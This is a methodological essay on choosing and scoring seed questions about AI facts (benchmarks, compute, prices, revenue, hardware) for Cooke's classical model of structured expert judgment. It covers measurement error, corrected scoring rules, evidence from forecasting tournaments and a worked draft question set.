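Her average accuracy is 0.39, slightly above the 0.31 from the published figures, because one of her misses may not have been a miss. The spread from 0.075 to 0.83 matters more than the average. If the draws don't affect the record of her colleague, whose accuracy is 0.014, her share of the weight ranges from 72% to 97%, so she gets most of it whatever the true answers are. If her share had ranged from 10% to 90%, the weights would have depended mainly on which version of the facts was right.

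The drawn values must come from the distribution of the truth given the published figure. Adding random error to the published figure doesn't achieve this, because the figure already contains one error and the added error is a second one. A good expert's 90% range would then contain only 82% of the drawn values if the error is half her spread, and 66% if it is equal. In both cases, scoring her against the published figure itself would be better.

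To avoid this, the analyst has to combine the published figure with a prior, a distribution for what the truth was likely to be before anyone measured it. The draws then centre on a value between the published figure and the centre of the prior. If the published figure is already a best estimate from all the evidence, as Epoch's compute figures are meant to be, the analyst can draw directly from the stated interval, such as the factor of three for figures graded Confident.

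The other mistake is to use each expert's own distribution as the prior. This pulls the drawn answers towards her median, so every expert looks better calibrated. An overconfident expert gains the most because her narrow distribution has the strongest pull. The analyst has to use the same prior for the whole panel. That choice is itself an untested judgment, so it is worth repeating the calculation with another prior.

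### Adding the error to the expert's range

Alternatively, the analyst can leave the answer alone and widen the expert's distribution before scoring it. If her distribution is normal with standard deviation σ, and the measurement error has standard deviation ω, the widened distribution has standard deviation √(σ² + ω²). The widened distribution is the one she should have given if the question had asked for the measured value.

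The adjustment restores a good expert's record exactly, but it also helps a bad expert. The table compares an expert whose 90% ranges are right with a colleague whose medians are equally good but whose ranges are half as wide. The size of the error is given relative to the good expert's spread.

| Expert | Error | True values caught | Measured values caught | Measured values caught after widening |
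|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well judged | Half | 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Well judged | Equal | 90% | 76% | 90% |
| Ranges half as wide | Half | 59% | 54% | 70% |
| Ranges half as wide | Equal | 59% | 44% | 81% |

When the error in the answer equals the good expert's spread, the gap between the two experts shrinks from 31 points to 9, which is too small for ten questions to detect reliably. A rough answer contains less information about who was right, so this is not really a fault of the method. But a seed with a large error contributes little, even after a correct adjustment.

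Experts in the classical model give only three quantiles, so the analyst would have to fit a curve before widening it. A simpler method is to keep the quantiles and change the share of measured values expected in each bin. If the error on every question is half of the expert's spread, the expected shares are about 7% in each outer bin and 43% in each inner one, instead of 5% and 45%. In the ten-question example, this raises the expert's accuracy score from 0.31 to 0.54. The revision that moves one answer to the top bin then lowers the score to 0.19, compared with 0.075 without the adjustment.

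The information score should still use the original ranges, because it measures how precise the expert was about the truth. Slides from a 2007 workshop at the European weather centre ECMWF make a related point about checking weather forecasts. A rank histogram, which counts where the observation falls among a set of forecasts, works much like Cooke's bins. The analyst can attribute measurement error to either the forecast or the observation without changing this count, because it doesn't measure how sharply forecasts tell cases apart. The choice matters for tests that do.

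Widening also makes scores from different sets of questions hard to compare. Bach, Baptista and colleagues (2024) note in *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* that a score still rewards honest forecasts after noise is added to them, but that rankings can mislead if noise levels differ. Everyone in a Cooke panel answers the same seeds, so this problem arises mainly when experts skip questions or the analyst compares panels.

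### Scoring rules that correct for the error

Weather researchers have also built the correction into the score. They usually use proper scoring rules, which give a forecaster the best average score if she states what she believes. One is the logarithmic score. For a normal forecast with median μ and standard deviation σ, and leaving out a constant, it is

S = ln σ + (x − μ)² / 2σ²

where x is the true value and a lower score is better. When the true value is unavailable and researchers use a measured value y, the rule favours the wrong forecaster. Suppose the true values have a standard deviation of 1 around everyone's median, and so do the measurement errors. A forecaster who states 1 averages 0.50 against the truth, while one who states 1.41 averages 0.60, so the first is better. Against the measured values they average 1.00 and 0.85, and the second wins.

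Ferro (2017), in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, proposed corrected scores that have the right average. For the logarithmic score, the correction subtracts the expected squared error of the measurement:

S(Ferro) = ln σ + ((y − μ)² − ω²) / 2σ²

The score is right only on average over many questions. On a single question, for example, if the measured value equals the forecaster's median, the squared term is negative, and she scores better than any true value would allow.

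Naveau and Bessac (2018), in *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models*, used more information to reduce this scatter. They assume that the analyst also knows how the truth is distributed, with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, and they average the score over the values the truth could have, given the measurement:

S(corrected) = ln σ + ((ȳ − μ)² + v) / 2σ²

ȳ = (ω²μ₀ + σ₀²y) / (σ₀² + ω²) and v = ω²σ₀² / (σ₀² + ω²)

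Here ȳ is a compromise between the measured value and the prior mean, and v is the remaining uncertainty. They prove that this score never varies more than Ferro's. It gives the exact result that the repeated draws approximate, using algebra instead of simulation.

In a worked example, a forecaster gives a median of 60 with a standard deviation of 6. The published benchmark score is 72.6 with an error of 4, and the prior is centred on 65 with a standard deviation of 8. Her plain score is 4.00, Ferro's is 3.77, and Naveau and Bessac's is 3.67. All three penalise her heavily because the answer is far from her median even after a generous allowance for error.

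Bessac and Naveau tested their version on 744 hourly wind-speed measurements from a station in Wisconsin, assuming an instrument error of 0.5 metres a second. The ideal average score, calculated from a fitted model of the wind, was 1.76. The plain score averaged 1.97 and the corrected score averaged 1.81, so the correction removed three quarters of the bias. It also reduced the standard deviation across the hours from 1.52 to 1.15.

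With ten seeds and that much variation, the average would have a standard error of about 0.36 even after the correction, which is larger than the whole bias of 0.21. A weather service with thousands of forecasts gains much more from these scores than an analyst with ten questions. The formulas also require a known error size, which few AI sources publish, and Bessac and Naveau describe their cases as idealised.

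Cooke's statistical accuracy isn't an average of scores for single questions, so none of these corrections fits it directly. Ferro also gives a general method for outcomes that fall into categories, as Cooke's bins do, but ten questions are too few for such a correction. Suppose the measurement error equals a good expert's spread. A true hit then looks like a miss about 20% of the time, and a true miss looks like a miss about 65% of the time. If she has one apparent miss in ten, the estimated share of true misses is

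(0.10 − 0.20) / (0.65 − 0.20) ≈ −22%

which is impossible. For most panels, an analyst would do better to use the classical score with repeated draws, and to keep the corrected logarithmic score as a check on the ranking.

### Checking only the surprising answers

After the interviews, an analyst will naturally want to recheck any answer that surprised the experts. Correcting only the errors found this way favours the experts, because unsurprising answers can also be wrong and nobody rechecks them.

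Suppose the measurement error equals a good expert's spread, and a recheck always finds the true value. The analyst rechecks only the answers outside the expert's range. A well-judged expert's ranges contain 90% of the true values but appear to contain about 93.5%. A colleague's ranges, half as wide, contain 59% but appear to contain 71%. Rechecking every answer would have given the correct figures.

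In a panel, the bias favours the majority, because an answer is usually surprising when it contradicts most of the experts. Suppose eight experts expect a value near 40, one expects 10, and the source wrongly gives 38. Nobody rechecks the figure, and the only expert who was right is given less weight. If the source had given 10, the analyst would have rechecked it.

Weather researchers know of a similar problem. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) examines forecasts of record-breaking heat. If researchers look only at places where a record fell, forecasts that tend to be too hot do well, because this leaves out the records they wrongly predicted. In the places where records fell, a single run of the European centre's physics-based model had a much smaller error than the average of its whole set of runs. Wessel and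 colleagues attribute this to the selection, because an average is always less extreme than many of the runs behind it. They set their thresholds using temperatures from 1979 to 2017, before looking at the 2022 outcomes.

An analyst can do the same by checking all the answers before the interviews. If there isn't time, she can check a random sample and use its error rate to set the size of the error in the repeated draws. Wessel and colleagues also repeated their comparison using measurements from weather stations and got the same ranking. For AI seeds, an analyst can score the panel once with each of two sources, which is a quick way to test whether the weights depend on the choice of source.

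### Many answers from one source

So far, the errors in different answers have been treated as independent, so they partly cancel. But when several answers come from one source, a mistake in its method can push them all the same way. In each round of draws, the analyst should therefore draw one shared error per source and apply it to all of that source's answers.

Whether the errors are independent or shared can make a large difference. Suppose the three answers in the expert's third bin all come from one database, and each has a 30% chance of belonging in the highest bin. If the errors are independent, any number of the three may move to that bin, but if they are fully shared and the answers lie equally close to her 95% quantiles, either all three move or none does.

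| Answers that move to the top bin | Statistical accuracy | Probability, independent errors | Probability, shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | 34% | 70% |
| One | 0.075 | 44% | 0% |
| Two | 0.006 | 19% | 0% |
| Three | 0.0001 | 3% | 30% |

When several answers share an error, the expert's score is unaffected in most cases and almost zero in the rest. Drawing each answer separately would give a 3% risk of the worst outcome, when the real risk is 30%.

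If all the published figures are above an expert's medians, she may be biased, or the figures may share an error. Calleo, in his work on dependent seeds, points out that a single set of answers can't fully separate these explanations, and that a carelessly fitted adjustment would excuse the experts who really are biased. An analyst needs outside evidence, such as a second source or the source's record on figures that companies later disclosed.

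Calleo's correction replaces the number of seeds with the smaller number of independent seeds that would carry the same information. In his simulations, ten strongly related seeds carried about as much information as six independent ones. Using six instead of ten in the ten-question example raises the expert's accuracy from 0.31 to about 0.53. After the revision that hurt the expert's score, it raises that score from 0.075 to about 0.23. The adjustment raises every expert's score and leaves their order unchanged if they all share the same dependence, so it mainly keeps good experts above the cut-off.

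Each additional question from the same source helps less. Calleo calculates that if every pair of seed questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, any number of them is equivalent to at most about 15 independent ones. Even with a hundred figures from one database, an analyst might not be able to tell whether the experts or the database was wrong.

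## Which expertise does each kind of fact test?

A seed question with a firm answer is useful only if it tests knowledge or judgment that the target question also requires. An expert may answer questions about benchmark scores well because she runs evaluations, reasons well about numbers, or recently read the leaderboard.

### Remembering, reasoning and knowing how little one knows

Suppose the seed question asks for the pre-training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta put at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. One expert half remembers the figure, another multiplies estimates of the parameter and token counts, and a third knows only that large models take between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP.

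| How the expert answers | 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles (FLOP) | Information score |
|---|---|---|
| Remembers the figure | 3.5, 3.7 and 4.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.4 |
| Reasons from parts | 1.5, 3.5 and 8 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 |
| Knows the rough scale | 10²⁴, 2 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ | 0.03 |

The answer falls in the third bin for all three experts, so the question affects their statistical accuracy equally. Each judged well how much they didn't know. But if they answered every seed question this way, the expert who remembers the answer would get about 75% of the weight, and the one who knows only the scale would get less than 1%. Nobody can remember the answer to a target question, so much of that 75% could come from recall, which doesn't help there.

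Reasoning from parts carries over better. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains how he estimated the share of American ride-hailing trips that self-driving cars would provide. The question gave a starting value of 0.27% for late 2024. He checked what the figure covered (only one company, Waymo), looked for evidence of growth and settled on a doubling every year:

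0.27% × 2³ ≈ 2.2% in 2027, and 0.27% × 2⁶ ≈ 17.3% in 2030

The median expert on the same panel said 7.3% for 2027. Mayland thinks he gave more weight to regulation and other physical obstacles. He also gave a 2% chance that AI would help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, by 2027, because the prize rules require two years to pass after publication. He had to read the rules carefully to make that forecast, but he didn't need to know anything about AI. He warns that when a question is badly defined, 100 people may be forecasting 100 different things.

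### What each kind of fact requires

| Kind of fact | What a good range requires | Who is likely to have it | Target questions it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | How recent models do on similar tasks, and how much the harness adds | People who run evaluations | Which tasks next year's models will manage |
| Training compute | Model sizes, chip speeds and the length of training runs | Engineers who train large models, hardware analysts | The size of future training runs |
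| Release dates and milestones | How developers stage releases, and what a judge would accept as proof | People who manage or closely follow releases | When a capability will become available |
| Prices | Token use, caching and the effect of reasoning effort | Developers who pay the bills | The cost of automating a job |
| Usage and revenue | Survey wording, accounting terms and recent growth | Survey economists, investors | Adoption and its effects on employment |
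| Chips and power | Sales, price per chip and what a megawatt figure covers | Semiconductor and energy analysts | How much computing a company or country will have |

A test question most resembles its target when the target is the same quantity at a later date. Questions about dates resemble their targets least. For example, the 111 days between DeepSeek's preview and its general release depended on one company's habits, and someone who knows those habits may have no idea when AI will be able to run a laboratory.

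The middle columns are based on what the work involves, not on test results. Job titles may be a poor guide to what people know. In the first three waves of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute, only 32 of 408 comparisons between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists showed a statistically significant difference, about as many as chance would produce. The groups made similar forecasts, but they might still differ on known facts, since an economist has less reason to know a V100's speed.

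### Benchmarks, revenue and public concern in 2025

AI Digest's survey, whose revenue question had a stale starting value, offers the most direct comparison between kinds of fact. Respondents forecast values for the end of 2025, and some also gave 80% ranges. Epoch AI compared them with the outcomes:

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that held the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
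| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

Across the five benchmarks, 81% of the ranges contained the outcome, close to the stated 80%. Across revenue and public concern, 65% did. All the ranges on a question are checked against the same outcome, so the 57.7% for revenue reflects one result that surprised many people rather than 111 independent tests. With only two questions outside the benchmarks, the gap is at most suggestive.

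The forecasts missed for different reasons. On Cybench, some respondents didn't extrapolate the existing trend. Many also thought that developers would be reluctant to publish high scores on a hacking benchmark because these would attract scrutiny. Knowing what models can do wouldn't have prevented this mistake about company behaviour. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents correctly noted that developers were optimising for the benchmark, but their forecasts were too high. On RE-Bench, a few forecasts exceeded 1.82, the theoretical maximum implied by the limits listed with the question. Those respondents knew the subject well enough to answer but hadn't worked through the limits.

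The FrontierMath forecast appears to be the most accurate, partly by luck. The median was about 30% below the outcome among respondents who answered before OpenAI announced o3 and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards, so the pooled median fell between an underestimate and an overestimate.

The respondents weren't a typical expert panel either. AI Digest recruited most of them through X and its newsletter. Of the 421 respondents, 73% reported professional or academic experience in AI, and four fifths of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. This half gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest and were slightly less accurate, though the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.39).

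### Errors that cancel

For an earlier tournament, the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from Metaculus in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of them had clear answers. Overall, the forecasts showed no bias, but they were too low on benchmarks and too high on computing hardware and the number of research papers. Forecasts of economic indicators were slightly too high, but chance could explain the difference.

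This matters for Cooke's score, which pools all the seeds. Suppose an expert answers five questions on benchmarks and five on hardware. All five benchmark results are above her median, with one above her 95% quantile, and all five hardware results are below her median, with one below her 5% quantile.

| Seeds scored | Answers in each bin | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Five on benchmarks | 0, 0, 4, 1 | 0.06 |
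| Five on hardware | 1, 4, 0, 0 | 0.06 |
| All ten | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 |

Her pooled score is the best possible with ten questions, even though she consistently underestimates what models can do and overestimates the hardware. If the target is about capabilities, the 0.83 is badly misleading. Five questions are too few to prove a bias, but an analyst who looked at each category separately would see the pattern.

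The hardware errors were partly due to temporary causes. The largest were on graphics-chip prices, which rose when the pandemic disrupted supply and cryptocurrency miners bought up chips. Other questions were about the TOP500 list of supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and some of the leading machines on it had no graphics chips. Counts of new papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in research. The tournament is therefore fair evidence that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks, but much weaker evidence that they overestimate the compute that matters for training AI.

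On Metaculus's logarithmic score, where a flat distribution gets 0, the tournament forecasts averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site. AI may be a harder subject, but many of the tournament questions also closed more than a year before their answers were known, which is unusual for the site.

### Experts against superforecasters

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 allows a comparison between kinds of people. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Four concerned AI performance, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened:

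| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On average, the experts gave the outcomes about two and a half times as much probability. But across all 38 questions, experts on their own subjects and superforecasters were equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than educated members of the public.

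Forecasts about climate technology are a reason to interpret the AI experts' lead cautiously. As in AI, the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, but progress in climate technology was slow. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and domain experts $3.50. People may be optimistic about the technology they work on, which raises their scores when the technology does well. Four AI questions, all on performance, aren't enough to tell whether the experts were optimistic or knew more.

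Part of the difference between the AI experts' and superforecasters' forecasts came from knowledge of current results. In the tournament's first stage, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%. At about that time, Google's Minerva model had raised the record from 7% to 50%. The AI experts gave higher forecasts, perhaps only because they had heard the news, and the superforecasters raised theirs later. One participant skipped the MMLU question because he had seen GPT-4's result months before the public did.

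The forecasts on computing show the same weakness. Hadshar reports in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that some forecasters based their estimates of future hardware prices on outdated data, and so predicted a lowest price above the one already available. A seed question on the current price would have exposed the error before anyone used the forecast. This case is probably the best argument for asking about known facts, because the error concerned the present and the analyst could have checked it the same day.

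Participants also forecast how much compute for the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024. Hadshar gives medians of $35 million for superforecasters and $60 million for experts. Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 was already $60 million. The low forecasts rested partly on beliefs that training costs had been stuck around $10 million for years and that developers were running out of text to train on. The experts' median isn't a fair test of AI expertise, because too few AI specialists answered for a separate analysis and about a third of the "experts" on these questions specialised in dangers other than AI.

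Forecasters in the Metaculus tournament erred in the opposite direction. They were too optimistic about hardware, while forecasters in 2022 underestimated both how much computing a dollar would buy and how much developers would spend. "Compute" is therefore too broad a category to assign to one kind of expertise, because knowing the retail price of a graphics card is different from knowing what a company will pay for its largest training run.

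### One early result from the expert panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has over 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, but most of its questions can't be fully answered until 2027 or later. One from late 2025 already has a partial answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

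The institute takes this as a sign that the median expert substantially underestimates progress. A reader replied that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them. The four leading models before it had each solved one, for three different problems in all, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total that any model had solved. A model with a 14% chance of solving each problem would solve at least five about one time in twenty. The experts' estimates were probably too low, but a single score on 15 problems can't show by how much.

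The superforecasters also disagreed among themselves, and a quarter of them expected at least 60% by 2030, which is faster progress than the median forecast. The panel's newer questions include METR's time horizon, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* lists as a topic of the eighth wave. That question could be a good test for people who build evaluations, if METR keeps publishing time horizons for the strongest models.

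### From groups to individuals

All these results concern groups, but a seed question is supposed to tell one expert from another. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the individual forecasts. Individuals failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend, though many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules. Many people may have been far off even in a category where the median was accurate.

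*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) finds that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts comes from each person's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between people. That much disagreement leaves plenty of room for test questions to distinguish between experts, but nobody has shown that the experts who do better on one kind of AI fact also do better on another.

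Forecasts also test something different from questions about the past. Someone can know every Cybench score to date and still misjudge next year's, as respondents to the 2025 survey did even though they had the current score. If the target is a forecast, the panel also needs some seed questions that resolve after the panel answers them.

### Harm from misuse and loss of control

No published AI figure closely resembles the number of deaths from an AI-assisted biological attack or the chance that developers lose control of a system. Estimating the deaths requires knowledge of attackers, laboratories and public health. The chance of losing control depends on how future systems behave and whether people notice in time, and nobody has a record of comparable cases to use as test questions.

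AI Digest came closest with questions on whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its own models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a rise for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. Epoch AI thinks that respondents underestimated how much a model could help someone with only basic training, which is an error about misuse. But OpenAI decided the levels, so respondents also had to predict how it would apply its own rules. A fourth question, on persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI removed the category.

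The argument for using ordinary AI facts anyway is that statistical accuracy measures whether people know the limits of their knowledge. Many established experts in Cooke's panels did not, and there is reason to doubt disaster forecasts from an expert who is badly overconfident about current models. Some parts of a risk estimate also resemble known facts. For example, estimating how many attacks a criminal group could launch requires some idea of what the models can do and what they cost to run.

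However, Colson and Cooke's warning about almanac questions has some force here, because Nvidia's quarterly revenue is an almanac question to a virologist. If she gives wide, honest ranges on such seed questions, her statistical accuracy will be good but her information score will be close to zero. The classical model will then give nearly all the weight to people who follow the chip industry, who may know much less about viruses.

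In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-run questions also didn't correlate with beliefs about long-run risks, including extinction. Weighting that panel by short-run accuracy would therefore probably have left its central estimate about the same, while making it depend on fewer people. Short-run accuracy might still help people judge such risks, but the tournament can't show whether it does, because nobody knows the right answers.

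For targets like these, using known AI facts to filter experts is easier to defend than using them to rank experts. An analyst could exclude experts whose statistical accuracy is very poor and weight the others equally, so that the virologist's judgment still counts. Where the risk estimate has separate parts, the analyst could apply performance weights only to the parts that resemble the seed questions, such as how many tokens an attack would use, and have people chosen for other reasons estimate the number of deaths.

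## How would one assemble a set of seed questions on AI?

An analyst can draft questions on every kind of AI fact and then check each one before any expert sees it. The table shows a draft made up for illustration, which no panel has answered. It has two questions each on benchmark results, training compute, dates and milestones, prices, usage and revenue, and hardware and power. Some are loosely worded, as first drafts tend to be. The column of other answers lists values that a careful person could defend for the question as worded.

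| No. | Question | Answer | Source and date | Other defensible answers | Expertise tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What average partial-credit score, in per cent, did Claude Opus 4.8 get on the 108 tasks of OSWorld 2.0, with several tool calls per step? | 54.8 | XLANG Lab, 2026 | 54.2 | How far agents get with long computer jobs |
| 2 | What is METR's 50% time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, in minutes? | 320 | METR, January 2026 | 256 to 289 | Running evaluations |
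| 3 | How many FLOP did the pre-training of Trinity Large take, if a combined multiply-and-add counts as two? | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | *UberWeb*, 2026 | A few per cent either way | Model design and training data |
| 4 | How many FLOP did OpenAI use to train GPT-4.5? | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Epoch AI's list, November 2026 | Up to 2.6 × 10²⁶ | The scale of large training runs |
| 5 | How many days passed between DeepSeek's V4 preview and the general release of V4 Pro? | 111 | DeepSeek's release list, 2026 | 110 | How developers stage releases |
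| 6 | How many days after 30 June 2025 did a company first announce a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad that the coordinators had certified? | 21 | Google DeepMind, 21 July 2025 | None | Following research milestones |
| 7 | On DeepSWE, how many times as much did Claude Sonnet 5 cost at extra-high reasoning effort as at low effort? | 5.2 | *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, 2026 | None known | Paying for and running agents |
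| 8 | By what factor does the price of a fixed level of AI performance fall each year? | 13 | Epoch AI, September 2026 | 1.7 to 200 | Competition between sellers |
| 9 | In early May 2026, what percentage of US businesses with employees had used AI in any business function in the past two weeks? | 19.8 | Census Bureau, period to 3 May 2026 | About 19 to 21 | Business surveys |
| 10 | How much revenue, in billions of dollars, did Anthropic book from July to September 2026? | 16.96 | Anthropic's Form S-1, autumn 2026 | 16.8 to 17.0 | The growth of AI companies |
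| 11 | What was Nvidia's data-centre revenue, in billions of dollars, in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026? | 107.6 | Nvidia's results for that quarter | 106 | The chip market |
| 12 | How many terawatt-hours of electricity did the world's data centres use in 2025, leaving out cryptocurrency mining? | 485 | IEA, 2026 | 448 to 536 | Energy use |

### A screening test

Uncertainty about an answer matters less if the experts are very unsure themselves. The analyst can therefore compare two widths:

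ratio = width of the range of defensible answers / width of a competent expert's 90% range

For quantities that people think about in multiples, such as training compute, the widths are differences between logarithms. The ratio approximates the size of the measurement error relative to the expert's spread. An error a quarter as large as her spread hardly affects her record, but one as large as her spread makes her look overconfident. A reasonable rule is to keep a question if the ratio is below 0.25, tighten the wording if it is between 0.25 and 0.5, and replace the question if it is above 0.5.

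The experts' ranges in this table are guesses, but the results don't depend much on them:

| Question | Defensible answers | Competent expert's 90% range | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9. Businesses using AI | 19 to 21% | 12 to 30% | 0.11 | Pass |
| 2. METR's time horizon | 256 to 320 minutes | 150 to 600 minutes | 0.16 | Pass |
| 12. Data-centre electricity | 448 to 536 TWh | 380 to 620 TWh | 0.37 | Tighten |
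| 4. GPT-4.5's training compute | 6.4 × 10²⁵ to 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁵ to 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 0.64 | Fail |
| 8. Yearly fall in price | 1.7 to 200 times | 5 to 60 times | 1.9 | Fail |

For GPT-4.5, the defensible answers differ by a factor of about 4.1 and the expert's range spans a factor of 9, so the ratio is ln 4.1 / ln 9 = 0.64. The METR question passes even though METR has revised the figure several times, because a good expert could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Naming the IEA and its 2026 estimate is enough to fix the electricity question.

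An analyst can replace the guesses with ranges from a dry run. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, recommend having one or two experts from the field try out the questions. These experts can't then serve on the panel. Their ranges will probably be too narrow, since most experts in Colson and Cooke's review were statistically inaccurate. Narrow ranges make the ratios too high, so the test is more likely to reject a usable question than to accept a bad one.

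The result also depends on who is on the panel. The defensible answers to the question about Nvidia's revenue differ by $1.6 billion. The ratio of that gap to the width of an expert's range is 0.02 for a benchmark designer who gives $60 billion to $150 billion, and 0.32 for a chip analyst who gives $105 billion to $110 billion. On a mixed panel, whoever chooses the questions should calculate the ratio from the narrowest range that any member is likely to give.

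### Repairing the failures

| Change | New question | Answer | Ratio | Cost in relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a source and date | What training compute did Epoch AI's list of large models give for GPT-4.5 in November 2026? | 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 0 | Rewards people who have read the list over people who know the training run |
| Choose an older, settled quantity | How many FLOP did training the original 2017 transformer take? | 7.0 × 10¹⁸ | 0.07 | Concerns a run about nine million times smaller than GPT-4.5's |
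| Ask for a ratio | In Epoch AI's price table, how many times cheaper was it to match GPT-3.5's MMLU score in October 2024 than in November 2022? | 286 | 0.05 | Concerns a level of performance from 2022, not the best current models |

The transformer figure is firm because the researchers published the tokens per training step and the number of steps, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* calculates the total from these. The shorter formula gives a figure 38% higher, but that difference matters little for an expert who is unsure by a factor of ten either way. Knowing how researchers trained a small model in 2017 is weak evidence of knowing how OpenAI trains a large one now.

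Asking for a ratio wouldn't have fixed the GPT-4.5 question. GPT-4.5 used about 3 times GPT-4's compute by the listed figure and about 12 times by the estimate from the cluster's size, so the defensible answers still differ by a factor of four. The price ratio is reliable because both prices were on public lists. Rounding in the table allows a ratio from 267 to 308, which is a narrow range if a competent expert's range is 50 to 1,000.

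*Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) similarly used past changes in food prices as seeds and future changes as targets. But Hanea and Nane warn against asking for ratios if experts don't normally think in them. Developers who think in dollars per million tokens might do better if the analyst gave them the 2022 price of $20 and asked for the 2024 price.

### Firm facts are often old or famous

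The most certain answers in the draft are the revenue figures from company accounts, but anyone who follows the companies closely knows them. A question whose answer every expert remembers gives everyone a hit and makes an overconfident expert look better than she is. Older facts have a similar problem because they have had time to reach textbooks and talks.

The best seeds are exact figures that few people have memorised, such as the cost factor of 5.2 in question 7. Analysts can also calculate new figures from public data. Colson (2016), in *How to conduct a classical model study*, advises against questions whose answers experts can find with a search engine, and instead asks about subgroups of a dataset. One of her examples gives the average vocabulary score of children in a US survey, 90.66, and asks for the average among first-born children.

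The same method works for AI. In late November 2026, 38% of the models in Epoch AI's database had a training-compute figure. An analyst could give the experts that number and ask for the share among models released in 2026. The analyst could also use ARC Prize's table of scores for GPT-6 Astra and ask how much higher the model scored at maximum effort than at low effort on the Standard harness. The answer, 45.2 points, is harder to remember than the headline score of 62.7%.

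Questions about AI also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra less than eleven weeks after the release of GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $4.7 billion to $17 billion in two quarters. A question about a specific date keeps its answer, but within months it tests what an expert remembers about superseded models. It is therefore better to write the questions as templates and fill in new dates shortly before the interviews. This is easy for figures published on a schedule, such as Nvidia's results and the Census Bureau's survey, but harder for benchmark results, because the benchmarks change often.

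Templates also help with transparency. Hanea and Nane want analysts to publish all their questions, but future experts could then look up the answers.

Practitioners prefer figures that come out shortly after the interviews. Hanea and Nane rank seed questions by subject and timing:

| | Answer not yet published | Answer already exists |
|---|---|---|
| Same subject as the target | Most desirable | Reasonably desirable |
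| Neighbouring subject | Reasonably desirable | Last resort |

In a hypothetical example, a panel in November 2019 answers questions about unvaccinated children, with the official figures due in December. All twelve questions in the draft are about the past, so they are at best reasonably desirable on this scale. Questions 9, 10 and 11 can easily be turned into forecasts, because the next figure always comes out within about three months. Few other AI facts have a fixed publication date.

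### How many questions, and from how many sources

The recommended number of seed questions has risen over time. Cooke originally suggested eight to ten, and Colson's rule of thumb is at least ten. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Clemen's view that the method probably needs more than ten, but notes that each extra question takes experts' time. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 for a workshop of a day or more with up to 35 target questions, and say they base this on experience, not studies of fatigue. Cooke and Goossens observed that experts tire after two hours and advise limiting a session to half a day.

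Twelve questions is on the low side, and skipped questions reduce the number further. To test everyone equally strictly, Cooke and Goossens generally set the number of seeds in the formula to the smallest number that any expert answered. If a policy specialist skips four questions on chips and power, they score the whole panel as if there were only eight seeds. When an expert says "I don't know that", Cooke and Goossens reply that nobody does, and that someone who is very unsure should give a very wide range.

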